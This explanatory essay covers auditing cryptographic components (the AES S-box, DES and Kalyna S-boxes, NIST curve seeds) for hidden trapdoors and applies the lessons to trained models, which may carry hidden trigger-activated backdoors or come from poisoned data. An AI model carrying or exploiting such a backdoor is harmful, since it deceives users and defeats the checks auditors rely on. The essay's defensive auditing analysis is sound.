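# Checking for hidden trapdoors: what the AES S-box, searched S-boxes and Dual_EC_DRBG suggest for auditing trained models

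## What a hidden trapdoor is and what an auditor is asked to establish

A trapdoor is a concealed property of a technical object that gives an advantage to whoever knows of it. In a cipher, it may let its holder read messages that look safely encrypted to everyone else. In a trained machine-learning model, where the usual term in papers is "backdoor", it may make the model behave differently whenever a particular feature, the trigger, appears in the input. Cryptographers have worried about trapdoors in other people's designs since the 1970s, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) altered some tables in the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES). They have since developed a set of checks and a fair idea of what each can establish. People who audit trained models face a related problem with much less experience. In both fields the auditor starts from a finished artifact,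 which may be a table of numbers, a constant or a file of model weights, and has to decide how far to trust it.

### Ciphers, S-boxes and random numbers

A cipher scrambles a message using a secret key, so that only someone with the key can recover it. NIST's *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (2001), the US government's specification of the most widely known cipher, defines a block cipher as a family of permutations of fixed-length blocks, from which the key selects one. AES blocks are 128 bits long, so for any key, AES pairs each possible 128-bit input with a unique 128-bit output.

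Nobody could write out a permutation that large, so designers assemble it from small parts and repeat a simple round many times (10, 12 or 14 times in AES, depending on the key length). Each round mixes in key material, spreads the influence of each bit across the block, and applies a non-linear step. The non-linear step is essential because if every output bit were a sum, without carrying, of certain input bits and key bits, an eavesdropper who knew a few messages and their encryptions could find the key by solving a system of linear equations.

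The non-linearity usually comes from an S-box (short for substitution box), a small fixed table that replaces each input value with another. A typical S-box has 256 entries of 8 bits each. In the S-box of Kuznyechik, a block cipher that Russia standardised in 2015, 0 becomes 252, 1 becomes 238, and so on up to 255, which becomes 182. Many ciphers have no other source of non-linearity, so their security depends heavily on this table.

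Designers publish an S-box as a table because that is the simplest complete description of something so small. The table alone is enough for a programmer to implement the S-box and for an analyst to compute its standard properties. But it doesn't show why the designers chose those entries, and Bonnetain, Perrin and Tian (2019) complain in *Anomalies and Vector Space Search* that some designers use the format to avoid disclosing how they generated them.

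A cipher also needs keys that an attacker can't guess, and a random number generator produces them. *Recommendation for Random Bit Generator (RBG) Constructions* (Barker, Kelsey and colleagues, 2025) defines a random bit generator as a device or algorithm whose output is effectively indistinguishable from independent, unbiased bits. A deterministic generator produces this output by applying a fixed algorithm to a random starting value, called the seed. Anyone who learns the generator's internal state can compute its later output, at least until fresh randomness is added, and may then be able to work out the keys. Some of these algorithms contain published constants, and we can ask who chose them and how, as with the entries of an S-box.

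### What designers measure in an S-box

Two measurements dominate. Both describe how far the table departs from the unpredictability that a designer wants.

The differential property concerns pairs of inputs. Take two inputs that differ in a chosen pattern of bits, a, and look at the pattern in which their outputs differ. For every a and every output pattern b, count the inputs x that satisfy

S(x ⊕ a) ⊕ S(x) = b,

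where ⊕ (exclusive-or, or XOR) compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The largest count for any non-zero a is the differential uniformity of the S-box.

The lecture notes *Block ciphers 3* (Karpman, 2017) print a 16-entry S-box from the cipher Serpent: 7, 2, 12, 5, 8, 4, 6, 11, 14, 9, 1, 15, 13, 3, 10, 0. Flipping the lowest bit of the input changes the output by the pattern 1110 for inputs 10, 11, 12 and 13, and no other pattern occurs for more than two inputs. An attacker who guesses 1110 is therefore right for four of the 16 inputs. Four is also the maximum for this table over all patterns of flipped input bits, and no 4-bit S-box has a lower maximum.

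The linear property concerns single inputs. An auditor can choose some of the input bits and some of the output bits, XOR each group down to one bit, and count the inputs for which the two results agree. If the results were unrelated, they would agree half the time. The linearity of the S-box is the largest gap, over all such choices, between the number of agreements and the number of disagreements. An 8-bit S-box of linearity 32 has some choice of bits for which the results agree on either 144 or 112 of the 256 inputs. A gap of 256 would mean that the two results always agree or always disagree, so that combination of output bits provides no nonlinearity.

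Designers want both numbers low because an attacker's prediction has to hold through many rounds, and the probabilities multiply. If an 8-bit S-box has differential uniformity 4, a prediction of any one output difference is correct with probability at most 4/256, or 1/64. A prediction that has to hold across ten such S-boxes is correct with probability at most 2^-60, if the S-boxes are treated as independent. The AES S-box, which its designers computed from a short published rule, has differential uniformity 4 and linearity 32, the lowest values known for its size.

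An auditor can compute both numbers exactly, over every input, on an ordinary computer. But good scores rule out only the weaknesses they measure, and Karpman warns more than once that a few key properties are unlikely to capture everything that matters about an S-box.

### How much room a designer has

An S-box that never sends two inputs to the same output is a permutation. For 8 bits there are 256! of them (256 × 255 × 254 and so on down to 1), or about 2^1684. For 4 bits there are 16!, or about 2^44, and researchers have searched all of them by grouping S-boxes with equivalent properties. The 8-bit space is far too large to search even with this grouping.

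A malicious designer could also use a table that looks acceptable. According to Karpman, a permutation drawn uniformly at random will almost certainly resist the standard attacks well, though not as well as the best constructions. Acceptable tables are therefore extremely common, and a designer could search an enormous number of them for one that also has an undisclosed property. This is why auditors ask where an S-box came from.

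### Three origins

Some components are rule-built, meaning that anyone can recompute them from a short published formula, as with the AES S-box. Others are search-found, meaning that a program tried many candidates and kept one because it scored well on chosen criteria. Karpman describes a typical procedure, in which the designer builds 8-bit S-boxes from random smaller ones, measures each result and stops at a satisfactory one. The rest are unexplained. *Russian Style (Lack of) Randomness* (Perrin and Bonnetain, 2019) lists four standardised algorithms whose designers never justified their S-boxes: the American ciphers Skipjack and CMEA, the Russian cipher Kuznyechik and the Russian hash function Streebog (a hash function condenses a message of any length into a short fingerprint). Perrin's thesis, *Cryptanalysis, Reverse-Engineering and Design of Symmetric Cryptographic Algorithms* (2017),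 sorts the 8-bit S-boxes of 53 algorithms by structure and classifies several as unknown.

These labels describe an artifact's documentation as much as the artifact itself. An unexplained table may turn out to follow a rule, and a table that its designers say they found by search may have been produced another way.

A trained model belongs with the search-found components. A program starts from roughly arbitrary weights and adjusts them until the model scores well on a chosen measure, such as how accurately it predicts the next word of a text. Nobody picks the individual weights, and no short formula yields them. Adjusting one candidate step by step differs from drawing many and discarding the failures, but the consequence for an auditor is the same. The score explains why the model has the properties it measures, but not why it has any others. A language model is also harder to audit in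 one respect, because it has far too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all, while an 8-bit S-box has 256.

### Trapdoor or accident

Many weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms are unintentional. Perrin's web page *On the S-Box of Streebog and Kuznyechik* (2020) gives the example of SHA-1, a hash function for which researchers found two different inputs with the same output.

A trapdoor, unlike such a flaw, is intentional. In *Backdoors*, Thomas and Francillon (2018) define a backdoor as an intentional construct, known to the system's implementer and unknown to its user, that compromises the security the user expects. In their account, a backdoor is present in the real system and in the developer's picture of it but missing from the user's, while an accidental vulnerability is present in the real system but missing from both pictures.

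This definition is sensible but hard to apply, because it depends on what someone knew or intended. Designers who plant a flaw can also disguise it as a mistake. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, in 1970. Heninger's *A History of Cryptographic Backdoors* quotes the owners' principle that a rigged algorithm, if discovered, should be "easily masked as implementation or human errors". Sound designs can also attract suspicion. Heninger recounts that outsiders suspected the NSA's changes to the DES S-boxes of being a backdoor, but the changes later proved to protect the cipher against differential attacks.

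Asked whether the Russian S-box hides a backdoor, Perrin answers that users do not need to know, and that what matters is whether its structure can lead to an attack. That seems right for someone deciding whether to use one particular cipher, but it is less satisfactory for someone deciding whether to accept the same supplier's next product. Intent also affects timing, because whoever planted a trapdoor has been able to use it from the first day, whereas an accidental flaw gives attackers no head start over defenders.

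Trapdoors also differ in how hard they are to find. In *A Family of Trapdoor Ciphers* (1997), Rijmen and Preneel call a trapdoor undetectable if finding it is computationally infeasible even for someone who knows its general form. They believed that some of their own ciphers met this standard, but *Cryptanalysis of Rijmen-Preneel Trapdoor Ciphers*, by Wu, Bao and colleagues, then showed how to find the trapdoor. The strength of an argument that something is undetectable therefore depends on how well it accounts for the available detection methods.

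### Three claims that an audit may test

"Is there a trapdoor in this?" is too coarse a question to audit. It helps to split it into three claims:

- **The origin claim:** the designers made the artifact in the way they state.
- **The structure claim:** the artifact contains no structure that an attacker can exploit.
- **The no-secret claim:** nobody holds a secret about the artifact that would give them an advantage.

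Support for one of these can leave the others exactly where they were.

An S-box can have an honest origin and still have an exploitable structure. One example is an S-box that only replaces each value by its multiplicative inverse in a finite field, a number system with 256 elements in this case. Anyone can verify its origin by recomputing the table, and its differential and linear scores are excellent. Yet Karpman points out that if the rest of the round is linear over the same field, the whole round has a simple algebraic description, which can make powerful attacks possible. The AES designers avoided this by adding a further step.

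The Russian S-box is a case where the origin claim failed but no successful attack was found. *Partitions in the S-Box of Streebog and Kuznyechik* (Perrin, 2019) reports that the designers said they preferred random search because it yields S-boxes without a pronounced analytical structure. Perrin then found a compact formula that reproduces the entire table. The designers insist that this is a coincidence, which is very hard to believe. But Perrin found no attack that uses the formula, so the claim that the S-box has no exploitable structure is suspect but not refuted.

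Heninger describes the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG as a design that could let whoever chose its constants recover users' secrets while remaining secure against everyone else. An outsider's failed attacks, even over years, therefore don't support the no-secret claim, because they give no evidence about whether someone else has the key.

The claims are partly connected. If an artifact had no exploitable structure, there could be no secret way to exploit it, so the no-secret claim would follow. But auditors never establish that such structure is absent, only that certain tests, run by certain people, found none. A well-documented origin also helps indirectly, because it leaves the designer less freedom. Perrin and Bonnetain argue that a trapdoor is much harder to hide in an algorithm when every component needs a clear justification. Rijmen and Preneel draw the same lesson for random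 choices, and ask designers to explain both how they generated the random bits and how they screened the results.

The three claims therefore require different kinds of work. An auditor can sometimes confirm an origin claim outright by regenerating the artifact and comparing the result with the original. A single attack can refute a structure claim; without one, confidence in the claim grows only slowly. The no-secret claim is about what people know, which no measurement of the artifact can directly show. Usually, an auditor can at best show that the designer had no opportunity to acquire a secret, or make any secret useless.

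All three claims also apply to a trained model. The origin claim is that the stated program, run on the stated data, produced these weights. The structure claim is that no trigger sets off concealed behaviour, and the no-secret claim is that nobody knows of such a trigger. Proving the origin claim does not show that the data were clean.

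## Rebuilding a component from its published rule: the AES S-box

A table built from a published rule is the easiest kind to audit, and the AES S-box is the best-known example. NIST invited the public to submit candidate ciphers in 1997, and in 2000 chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. Rijmen had already built trapdoor ciphers with Preneel, so he knew what a suspicious reader would look for. *AES Proposal* (Daemen and Rijmen, 1999) gives the rule for the S-box and a reason for each constant in the rule. Anyone can therefore run the rule, compare the result with the published table, and then ask how much choice the rule left its designers.

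### Arithmetic with bytes

The rule treats the 256 possible bytes as a finite field, a set of numbers in which adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing (except by zero) always give another member of the set. Each byte stands for a polynomial whose coefficients are its bits. For example, the byte 53 in hexadecimal (base 16) is 01010011 in binary, so it stands for x^6 + x^4 + x + 1.

To add two bytes, XOR them. To multiply them, multiply the polynomials, replace each coefficient by 0 if it is even and 1 if it is odd, and take the remainder after dividing by

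m(x) = x^8 + x^4 + x^3 + x + 1.

Taking the remainder brings the product back to eight bits. The polynomial m(x) is irreducible, meaning that its only factors are 1 and itself, so it works like a prime modulus in clock arithmetic. This gives every byte except 00 an inverse, a byte that multiplies with it to give 01.

A shortcut for multiplying by 02 by hand is to move every bit one place to the left and, if a 1 drops off the end, XOR the result with 1B. Every other product is an XOR of repeated doublings.

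### One entry by hand

In NIST's table the input 53 has the output ED (83 and 237 in decimal). The rule gets there in three steps.

The first step takes the inverse, which for 53 is CA. A program can find it by raising 53 to the 254th power, but confirming it takes only a few doublings. Multiplying 53 by 02, 04, 08, 10, 20, 40 and 80 gives A6, 57, AE, 47, 8E, 07 and 0E. Since CA is 80 ⊕ 40 ⊕ 08 ⊕ 02,

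53 • CA = 0E ⊕ 07 ⊕ AE ⊕ A6 = 01.

The byte 00 has no inverse, and the rule leaves it as 00 at this step.

The second step mixes the bits of the inverse, CA, which is 11001010 in binary. The bits are numbered from 7 on the left to 0 on the right. Each new bit i is the XOR of old bits i, i+4, i+5, i+6 and i+7, starting again at 0 after 7. New bit 0 combines old bits 0, 4, 5, 6 and 7, which are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, so it is 0. New bit 1 combines old bits 1, 5, 6, 7 and 0, which are 1, 0, 1, 1 and 0, so it is 1. The other six work the same way, and the result is 10001110, or 8E.

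The last step XORs the result with the constant 63, giving 8E ⊕ 63 = ED. The second and third steps together form an affine map, which is a linear map followed by the addition of a constant.

A program can compute the other 255 entries in an instant, but only from an exact specification. When Daemen and Rijmen explain their choices, they restate the affine map as a polynomial formula, with the bits numbered in the opposite order from the matrix in their specification. An auditor who applies the formula literally gets 2E for the input 53. Reversing the bit order gives the correct value, ED, so only the notation differs. A failed first comparison can look alarming, and an auditor should rule out differences in notation before considering other explanations.

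### What a match on all 256 entries proves

A full match proves that the table contains nothing beyond the rule. The match could not be a coincidence, since there are about 2^1684 possible tables. It also shows that the designers did not adjust any entries afterwards, because even one changed entry would show up. The same comparison detects a corrupted or doctored copy of the table in a software library.

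The match does not prove that Daemen and Rijmen derived the table from the published rule. They could have found the table another way and noticed the rule later. This hardly matters to an auditor, because the rule reproduces the whole table, so anything hidden in the table must also be in the rule. The AES table looks nothing like a random one, but its designers never claimed that it was random.

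So after the check, an auditor only has to question the choice of the inverse map, the polynomial m(x), the bit-mixing and the constant 63, rather than 256 unexplained numbers.

### The reasons for each choice

Daemen and Rijmen list five criteria for the S-box. It should be invertible and have low linearity and low differential uniformity. Its algebraic expression in the field of 256 elements should be complicated, but the S-box itself should be simple to describe.

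The AES designers took the inverse map from the cryptographer Kaisa Nyberg, whose 1993 Eurocrypt paper presented several constructions that meet the first three criteria.

Daemen and Rijmen added the affine map to protect against attacks that exploit inversion's simple algebra, such as interpolation, in which the attacker writes the cipher as a polynomial and works out its coefficients from known inputs and outputs. The map doesn't weaken the S-box on the first three criteria. The added constant cancels when two outputs are XORed, and the invertible linear part relabels the output differences without changing how often each occurs.

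Any linear map on eight bits is a sum of at most eight terms in this field, so the whole S-box is a polynomial with at most nine terms. A random table would typically need more than 250 terms. The designers made the expression more complicated, but it is still unusually short.

Some of the constants are better justified than others. For m(x), Daemen and Rijmen took the first irreducible polynomial of degree 8 in a textbook's list. This is easy to verify without the book, because m(x) is also the smallest of the 30 such polynomials when their coefficients are read as binary numbers.

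For the bit-mixing step, the AES designers multiply by a fixed polynomial modulo x^8 + 1, which they call the simplest modulus possible. The multiplier must share no factor with the modulus, or the step would not be invertible, and 128 polynomials qualify. The designers say they chose the one "with the simplest description", but their multiplier has five terms, while eight of the candidates have one term and 56 have three. They may have meant the simplest that also complicates the algebra enough, but they don't define simplicity, so an outsider can't derive their choice from the reason given.

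The designers chose the constant 63 so that no input maps to itself or to its bitwise complement, which anyone can verify from the table. This condition rules out most constants but doesn't single out 63, because 30-odd of the 256 possible constants satisfy it with the same inverse and multiplier.

### How much freedom the designers had

| Choice | Options | Reason given | Options left if the reason holds |
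|---|---|---|---|
| Field polynomial | 30 | First in a textbook's list | 1 |
| Multiplier | 128 | Simplest description | Unclear, at most 128 |
| Added constant | 256 | No input maps to itself or its opposite | 30-odd |

If the auditor ignores the stated reasons, the designers had at most 30 × 128 × 256 = 983,040 tables to choose from, just under 2^20. The true number may be lower, since two sets of choices could produce the same table. If the auditor accepts the reasons for the field polynomial and the constant but not the one for the multiplier, 128 tables remain.

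The difference between 2^20 and 2^1684 matters because a designer who wants a rare property has to search for it. Suppose a trapdoor works with only one table in 2^40. A designer who can publish any table can keep trying tables until one works, but a designer limited to 2^20 tables has roughly a one-in-a-million chance that any of them works, unless the trapdoor is related to the rule in some special way.

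All versions of the field with 256 elements are the same up to a linear relabelling of the bytes, so each of the 983,040 tables is the inverse map with an affine map before and after it. The tables therefore all have the same differential uniformity and the same linearity. A designer could not have made the S-box score worse on either measure through the choice of constants, though the constants might still affect how the S-box interacts with the rest of the cipher.

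Daemen and Rijmen believe that the structure of the whole cipher lacks the freedom "to hide a trap door". They justify its other parts in the same way as the S-box. The step that mixes four bytes together multiplies them by small constants (01, 02 and 03), which keep the step fast and spread changes as far as such a step can. For the byte shifts, they chose the simplest of the options that best resisted two known attacks. They add that a user who suspects a trapdoor could replace the S-box, and that even an average one would probably be enough to resist differential and linear attacks.

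### The rule is also a choice

The figure of 2^20 depends on which rules the auditor counts. Daemen and Rijmen used only affine maps that can be written as multiplication modulo x^8 + 1. Allowing every invertible affine map on eight bits would have given them about 2^70 tables, even with m(x) fixed. Nyberg's paper also contained other constructions, and nobody has a complete list of the rules that readers in 1999 would have found natural.

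A more serious problem is that the count measures protection only against a designer who searches for a rare table. It doesn't cover a designer who knows of a weakness in the rule itself, because every table in the family might share that weakness. If the designer knows that one of two possible rules is weak, one bit of freedom is enough to choose it.

A designer can know of an attack before it is public. The NSA, for example, knew of differential attacks years before academic researchers published them, as its changes to DES showed. The AES designers took the S-box's central map from someone else's paper, which had been public for years before they submitted Rijndael. To hide a trapdoor this way, they would have had to know of a flaw in the published construction that other cryptographers had missed. That is much less likely than a doctored table, but only cryptanalysis can address it.

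### The algebraic attack of 2002

Two years after NIST chose Rijndael, Courtois and Pieprzyk (2002) argued in *Cryptanalysis of Block Ciphers with Overdefined Systems of Equations* that the S-box's simple algebraic structure might make the cipher breakable.

Let y be the inverse of x, so that xy = 1. Written bit by bit, this becomes eight equations, each built from products of one bit of x and one bit of y. Multiplying xy = 1 by x gives x²y = x, and multiplying it by y gives xy² = y. Squaring in this field is linear on the bits, so each of these yields eight more equations of the same simple kind. Of the 24 equations, 23 hold for every input and the last fails only when x is 0. The S-box then applies an affine map to y, but the equations stay just as simple when y is replaced by the S-box's final output. We would expect a random 8-bit table to satisfy no such equations.

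Courtois and Pieprzyk tested many other permutations, including every power map on the field, and the inverse map always had the most equations of this type. It was therefore the worst by their new measure, although it does best against differential and linear attacks.

They then joined the equations for all the S-boxes in the cipher. Given one block of text and its encryption, finding a 128-bit AES key amounts to solving 8,000 quadratic equations in 1,600 unknowns. Such systems are generally very hard to solve, but they become easier when they have more equations than unknowns and few terms in each equation, as this one does.

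An existing method called XL would have taken about 2^330 steps, far more than the 2^128 needed to try every key. Courtois and Pieprzyk proposed a variant called XSL, which multiplies the equations by selected products of variables, treats every distinct product as a new unknown, and solves the resulting linear system. Their published version still failed against AES, because it needed 2^298 steps for 256-bit keys and trying every key takes 2^256. But they estimated that it might narrowly break Serpent, the runner-up in NIST's competition, and that a different version might break 128-bit AES in about 2^87 steps.

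The claim caused some alarm. Metzger (2002), in *possible attacks on AES*, forwarded to a cryptography mailing list an extract by the security writer Bruce Schneier that began, "AES may have been broken. Serpent, too. Or maybe not." Courtois went further in the abstract of a 2003 talk in Université de Rennes 1's *Séminaire de Cryptographie*, calling AES "an extremely weak cipher" against the new attacks. The mathematicians Don Coppersmith and T. T. Moh said the method would not work. Courtois and Pieprzyk replied in a note on their preprint that they had seen no serious argument against it. Yet by their own account the estimate was fragile, because raising one parameter by 2 would make the attack on 256-bit Rijndael slower than trying every key.

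To limit the number of new products, XSL never multiplies an equation by terms from the neighbouring S-boxes. In 2005, *An Analysis of the XSL Algorithm* showed that the equations describing the S-boxes therefore never enter the calculation, so the published method can't solve the system however large its parameters. The natural repair turns XSL back into the older XL method on a bigger system, and Cid and Leurent, who wrote the paper, estimated that this would take at least 2^492 steps for 128-bit AES.

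That refuted XSL as published, but it did not show that the algebraic structure was harmless. The equations hold, and someone might find a better way to use them.

### What the structure has cost by 2026

In July 2026, Nasr and Carlini's *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box* presented an improvement to the best attack on a version of AES-128 reduced from ten rounds to seven. The improvement depends on the inverse map. A language model, which Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) identifies as Claude Mythos Preview, found it without human help.

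The older attack, from 2013, guesses nine bytes of key material, and the new one manages without one of those guesses. Suppose that two values, a and a ⊕ d, enter an S-box and that the attacker sees both outputs after the cipher has XORed each with the same unknown key byte. XORing the two results cancels the key byte, and the constant 63 with it. The linear part of the affine map is public, so the attacker can undo it, which leaves

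1/a ⊕ 1/(a ⊕ d).

The inverse of this quantity is a²/d ⊕ a. The unknown a now appears only as a multiplier and a shift, and Nasr and Carlini remove both by combining many such values. With a table that had no structure, the first cancellation would still work, but the later expressions would not simplify.

The improvement makes the attack roughly 200 to 800 times faster, reducing it from 2^99 steps to between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4, depending on how one counts. Nobody can run an attack of this size, but Nasr and Carlini carried out the complete key recovery on a miniature AES with 24-bit blocks.

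In *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES*, submitted the day after Anthropic's announcement, Bao, Guo and colleagues (2026) also use a property of the inverse map to improve the 2013 attack. They write that the property was well understood, but that its usefulness outside purely algebraic attacks had "surprisingly remained unexamined". This is uncomfortable for an auditor, because the AES S-box is the most studied in the world and its designers had explained it 27 years earlier.

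Neither result endangers AES in use. The seven-round attack needs 2^105 chosen blocks encrypted under one key. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) estimates that just transmitting them at a terabyte per second would take about 20 trillion years. Nasr and Carlini report that the best single-key attack on all ten rounds is still only about four times faster than trying every key.

Leaving aside the two-bit gain on the full cipher, attackers have advanced by one round since 1999. That year, Daemen and Rijmen knew of no attack on more than six rounds that was faster than trying every key, and they added four more rounds as a margin. Slides by Sun, List and Zhang (2026) put the best key recovery on AES-128 at seven rounds, when the attacker may choose the messages. *Related-Differential Distinguishers on up to 7 Rounds of AES* (Yan, Tan and Qi, 2026) also reaches seven, one more than before,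 with a new way of telling the cipher apart from a random permutation. Practical attacks cover fewer rounds, and *Polytopic Sieving* (Kölbl, 2026) reports an advance in practical key recovery with very little data on four rounds.

So the 2002 objection was partly right. The inverse map does help attackers slightly, though through a different method from the one Courtois and Pieprzyk proposed. But it makes a poor trapdoor, because its structure is public and anyone who works out an advantage can use it.

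Courtois and Pieprzyk recommended that a cipher include at least a few fairly large, randomly generated S-boxes, and the 2026 attacks give that advice some support. But a random table has no rule from which others can rebuild it, so its designers would have to convince everyone that they had really drawn it at random. For AES, the published rule seems the better choice. It has made an infeasible attack on a shortened version of the cipher a few hundred times faster, but it also lets anyone recompute the whole table in a few lines of code.

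## Rerunning a search and counting the designer's choices

Designers who want to avoid the simple algebra of the AES S-box usually have to search for a table. The obvious method is to draw random permutations and keep a good one, but very good ones are rare. In *A method for generation of high-nonlinear S-boxes based on gradient descent* (2014), Kazymyrov, Kazymyrova and Oliynykov tried this on a cluster of 4,096 processors. They wanted 8-bit S-boxes with differential uniformity of at most 8, linearity of at most 56, and no quadratic equations like those that Courtois and Pieprzyk used against AES. They found 27 in 12 hours. When they required a linearity of 52, they found none in 48 hours, equivalent to about 22 years on one processor.

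They did far better by starting from a good table, the inverse map. Their improved method shuffles 26 of its 256 values at random, tests the result, and tries again until a table passes. It then applies an affine map so that no input maps to itself. In one hour the cluster produced 1,152 S-boxes with linearity 48. The AES S-box still scores better on both measures, so designers who use this method give up some resistance to the standard attacks to avoid the simple equations.

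### What an auditor needs for a rerun

An auditor can repeat a search exactly if the designers publish their criteria, their program, the seed of its random number generator, and the stopping rule, which determines when the search ends and which candidate it keeps. The same seed always gives the same "random" choices, so the search is then as reproducible as the AES rule. The auditor only has to run it and compare the tables.

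Any detail missing from the published account of a search gives the designer more freedom to choose the result. Without the seed, an auditor can make similar tables but not the published one, and can't tell how many seeds the designer tried. If the stopping rule is missing, the designer may have collected a thousand acceptable tables and picked one for a private reason. If the program is gone, as the designers of the Russian S-box say theirs is, nobody can repeat the search. The auditor then has to estimate how many different tables the designer could have published without anyone objecting. Training a model raises the same problem, since the result depends on random seeds and the order of the data.

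### DES and its secret criteria

IBM designed DES around 1974, and the US government made it a national standard in 1977. The cipher's eight S-boxes are tables that each replace six bits with four. The NSA had advised IBM on the design, and the government published the tables but not the reasons for them. Landau recounts in *Communications Security for the Twenty-first Century* that critics suspected a trapdoor and also believed the key was only 56 bits long so that the NSA could read the traffic.

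The design criteria for the DES S-boxes stayed secret until Coppersmith, one of the S-boxes' designers, published *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). Most of the criteria he lists protect against differential attacks. For example, if two inputs differ in exactly one bit, the outputs must differ in at least two. IBM's team knew of these attacks by 1974, but academic researchers didn't work them out until the late 1980s. After discussions with the NSA, the team kept the criteria secret because publishing them would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers.

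Readers don't have to take Coppersmith's word for all of this, because they can test the published tables against his list. One criterion is particularly telling. The designers had worked out that an attacker's most promising pattern involved three neighbouring S-boxes, and they arranged the tables to make it unlikely. In the final design, the most probable version works with probability

7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32 = 35/8192,

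or about 1 in 234, in every second round. Biham and Shamir used exactly this pattern when they published their differential attack on DES in the early 1990s. They needed about 2^47 messages of their own choosing, which made the attack impractical.

So the designers had been hiding a strength. The suspicion was still reasonable, because IBM and the NSA would have been just as silent about a trapdoor. Secrecy is weak evidence of malice, because designers can have many reasons for it, but it leaves an auditor with little to test. In 1976, though, a group at Stanford recovered several of the design criteria from the tables.

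Secrecy may also have weakened the cipher, because outside reviewers might have spotted a gap in the list of criteria if they had seen it in 1977. One criterion requires that no single output bit be close to a linear function of the input bits. Coppersmith writes that a stronger version, covering combinations of output bits, would have been more useful, but that as far as he remembers the team didn't use it. Landau gives the example of the fifth S-box, where one input bit equals the XOR of all four output bits for only 12 of the 64 inputs, instead of the 32 expected by chance. Mitsuru Matsui's linear attack exploits this bias and needs about 2^43 messages, which the attacker doesn't have to choose.

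Even with the criteria, nobody can rerun IBM's search, because Coppersmith published no program, seed or stopping rule. There are 2^256 possible tables of 64 four-bit entries. One criterion requires each table to consist of four permutations of 16 values, which leaves about 2^177. The other criteria reduce the number further, but more than one table meets them, since DES uses eight different S-boxes that all had to satisfy the same basic list. An auditor can confirm that the S-boxes meet the published criteria, but can't rule out that the designers also selected for something they didn't disclose.

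### Kalyna and its disclosed method

Ukraine was much more open about its block cipher Kalyna. According to *A New Encryption Standard of Ukraine* (2015), the cipher won a public competition that ran from 2007 to 2010, and a slightly modified version became the national standard in 2015. *Exponential S-Boxes* (Perrin and Udovenko, 2016) reports that the designers made Kalyna's four S-boxes by hill climbing, a search that improves a table in small steps.

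In their slides, the designers Oliynykov, Gorbenko and Kazymyrov report a linearity of 48 and a differential uniformity of 8 for each of Kalyna's four S-boxes. Kazymyrov and colleagues produced tables with the same scores from the inverse map, and two of the people behind that method also worked on Kalyna. An auditor can therefore measure the four S-boxes, run the published method, and see that it yields tables with the same scores, whereas outsiders could not make a comparable check on DES for 17 years.

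But Kazymyrov and colleagues give no seed, so their description is not enough to regenerate four particular tables. It also leaves the designer many tables to choose from. Rodinko, Oliynykov and Gorbenko (2017), in *Optimization of the High Nonlinear S-Boxes Generation Method*, reduced the time needed to find one such table to about 30 minutes on a single PC. At that speed, a thousand PCs could generate 2^20 of them in about three weeks.

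The last step of the method adds far more choices, because it applies one of roughly 2^70 affine maps on eight bits. These maps leave both scores unchanged, and about a third of the resulting tables should have no input that maps to itself. A designer with one good table can therefore make an enormous number of others with the same scores, with very little computation. None of this counts against Kalyna's designers, but it shows that disclosing a method reveals much less than disclosing a search that others can repeat.

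### Searches with an undisclosed goal

The designer of a search program can have it optimise for something that the documentation doesn't mention. In *Secret Agents Leave Big Footprints* (2003), Clark, Jacob and Stepney showed that this can work and looked for ways to detect it. They studied functions with eight input bits and one output bit, which are simpler than S-boxes but have similar quality measures. They ran an honest search 30 times, then ran 30 searches at each of five settings, each giving more weight to a hidden goal than the last. Many of the resulting functions still scored well on the public criteria.

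However, the hidden goal lowered the best non-linearity that the search reached. In 18 of the 30 honest runs, the function reached 116, the best that anyone had achieved. None of the 150 other runs did, although at the mildest setting every function reached 114. An auditor who knows what an honest search normally achieves might notice the shortfall. But Clark and colleagues point out that a designer with a better search method than the published ones could lose some non-linearity to the hidden goal and still match the best public results.

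They found another trace in the functions themselves. Each function is a string of 256 values, so they averaged the strings in the honest group and in a suspect group. They then removed the part of the suspect average that the honest average could account for, and measured how strongly each function resembled the remainder. At one setting, only one of the 30 suspect functions fell within the honest range. At the other settings, the groups overlapped more but were still visibly different.

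This was a demonstration rather than a usable test, because Clark and colleagues needed 30 functions made with the same hidden goal to compute the suspect average, and an auditor usually has one table. A designer who knows the test can also steer the search away from anything that would fail it, so auditors do better to choose some of their tests after they receive the artifact. The honest group is the more useful part of the idea, because anyone with the published program can run it many times to learn what its outputs normally look like.

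Clark and colleagues also recommend publishing everything needed to replay a search, but they doubt that a replay proves honesty. Their own honest scoring formula raises certain quantities to the power 3, and they ask, "Why 3?" They chose it because it worked well, but another exponent might have worked equally well. A designer with enough computing power could try many respectable formulas and publish the one whose result has the property they want. A rerun would match the published result but wouldn't reveal the searches the designer discarded.

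### Familiar numbers and unexplained seeds

Designers often need a constant or a seed whose value hardly matters, and they have to reassure readers that they didn't choose it for a hidden purpose. A common solution is to use a nothing-up-my-sleeve number, which is taken from a familiar source. *How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2015) lists several examples, including the sines of the numbers 1 to 64 in the hash function MD5 and the golden ratio in the cipher RC5.

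The constants of the NIST elliptic curves have no such source. An elliptic curve, for this purpose, is the set of solutions of an equation such as

y² = x³ − 3x + b,

with all arithmetic done modulo a large prime. Much of the encryption on the web uses a few standard curves of this form to agree on keys and to sign messages. Some curves are known to be weak, so it matters who chose b.

For the curves that NIST published in 2000, the coefficient b depends on a 160-bit seed. The hash function SHA-1 turns the seed into a number c, and b has to satisfy b²c = −27 modulo the prime. SHA-1 is hard to reverse, so a designer couldn't pick a convenient b and work back to a seed. But the designer could still try one seed after another. One standard describes this method as selecting a curve "verifiably at random". Bernstein and colleagues, writing as the BADA55 Research Team, object that users verify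 only a hash computation, which would succeed even if nobody had used any randomness.

The NSA supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from. In *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, Valsorda gives a second-hand account of their origin. Jerry Solinas of the NSA is said to have hashed an English sentence in 1997, something like "Jerry deserves a raise." His computer was later replaced and the exact wording was lost. He tried to reconstruct it but failed, and he died in 2023. Valsorda then offered $12,288 to whoever could find the inputs for all five curves.

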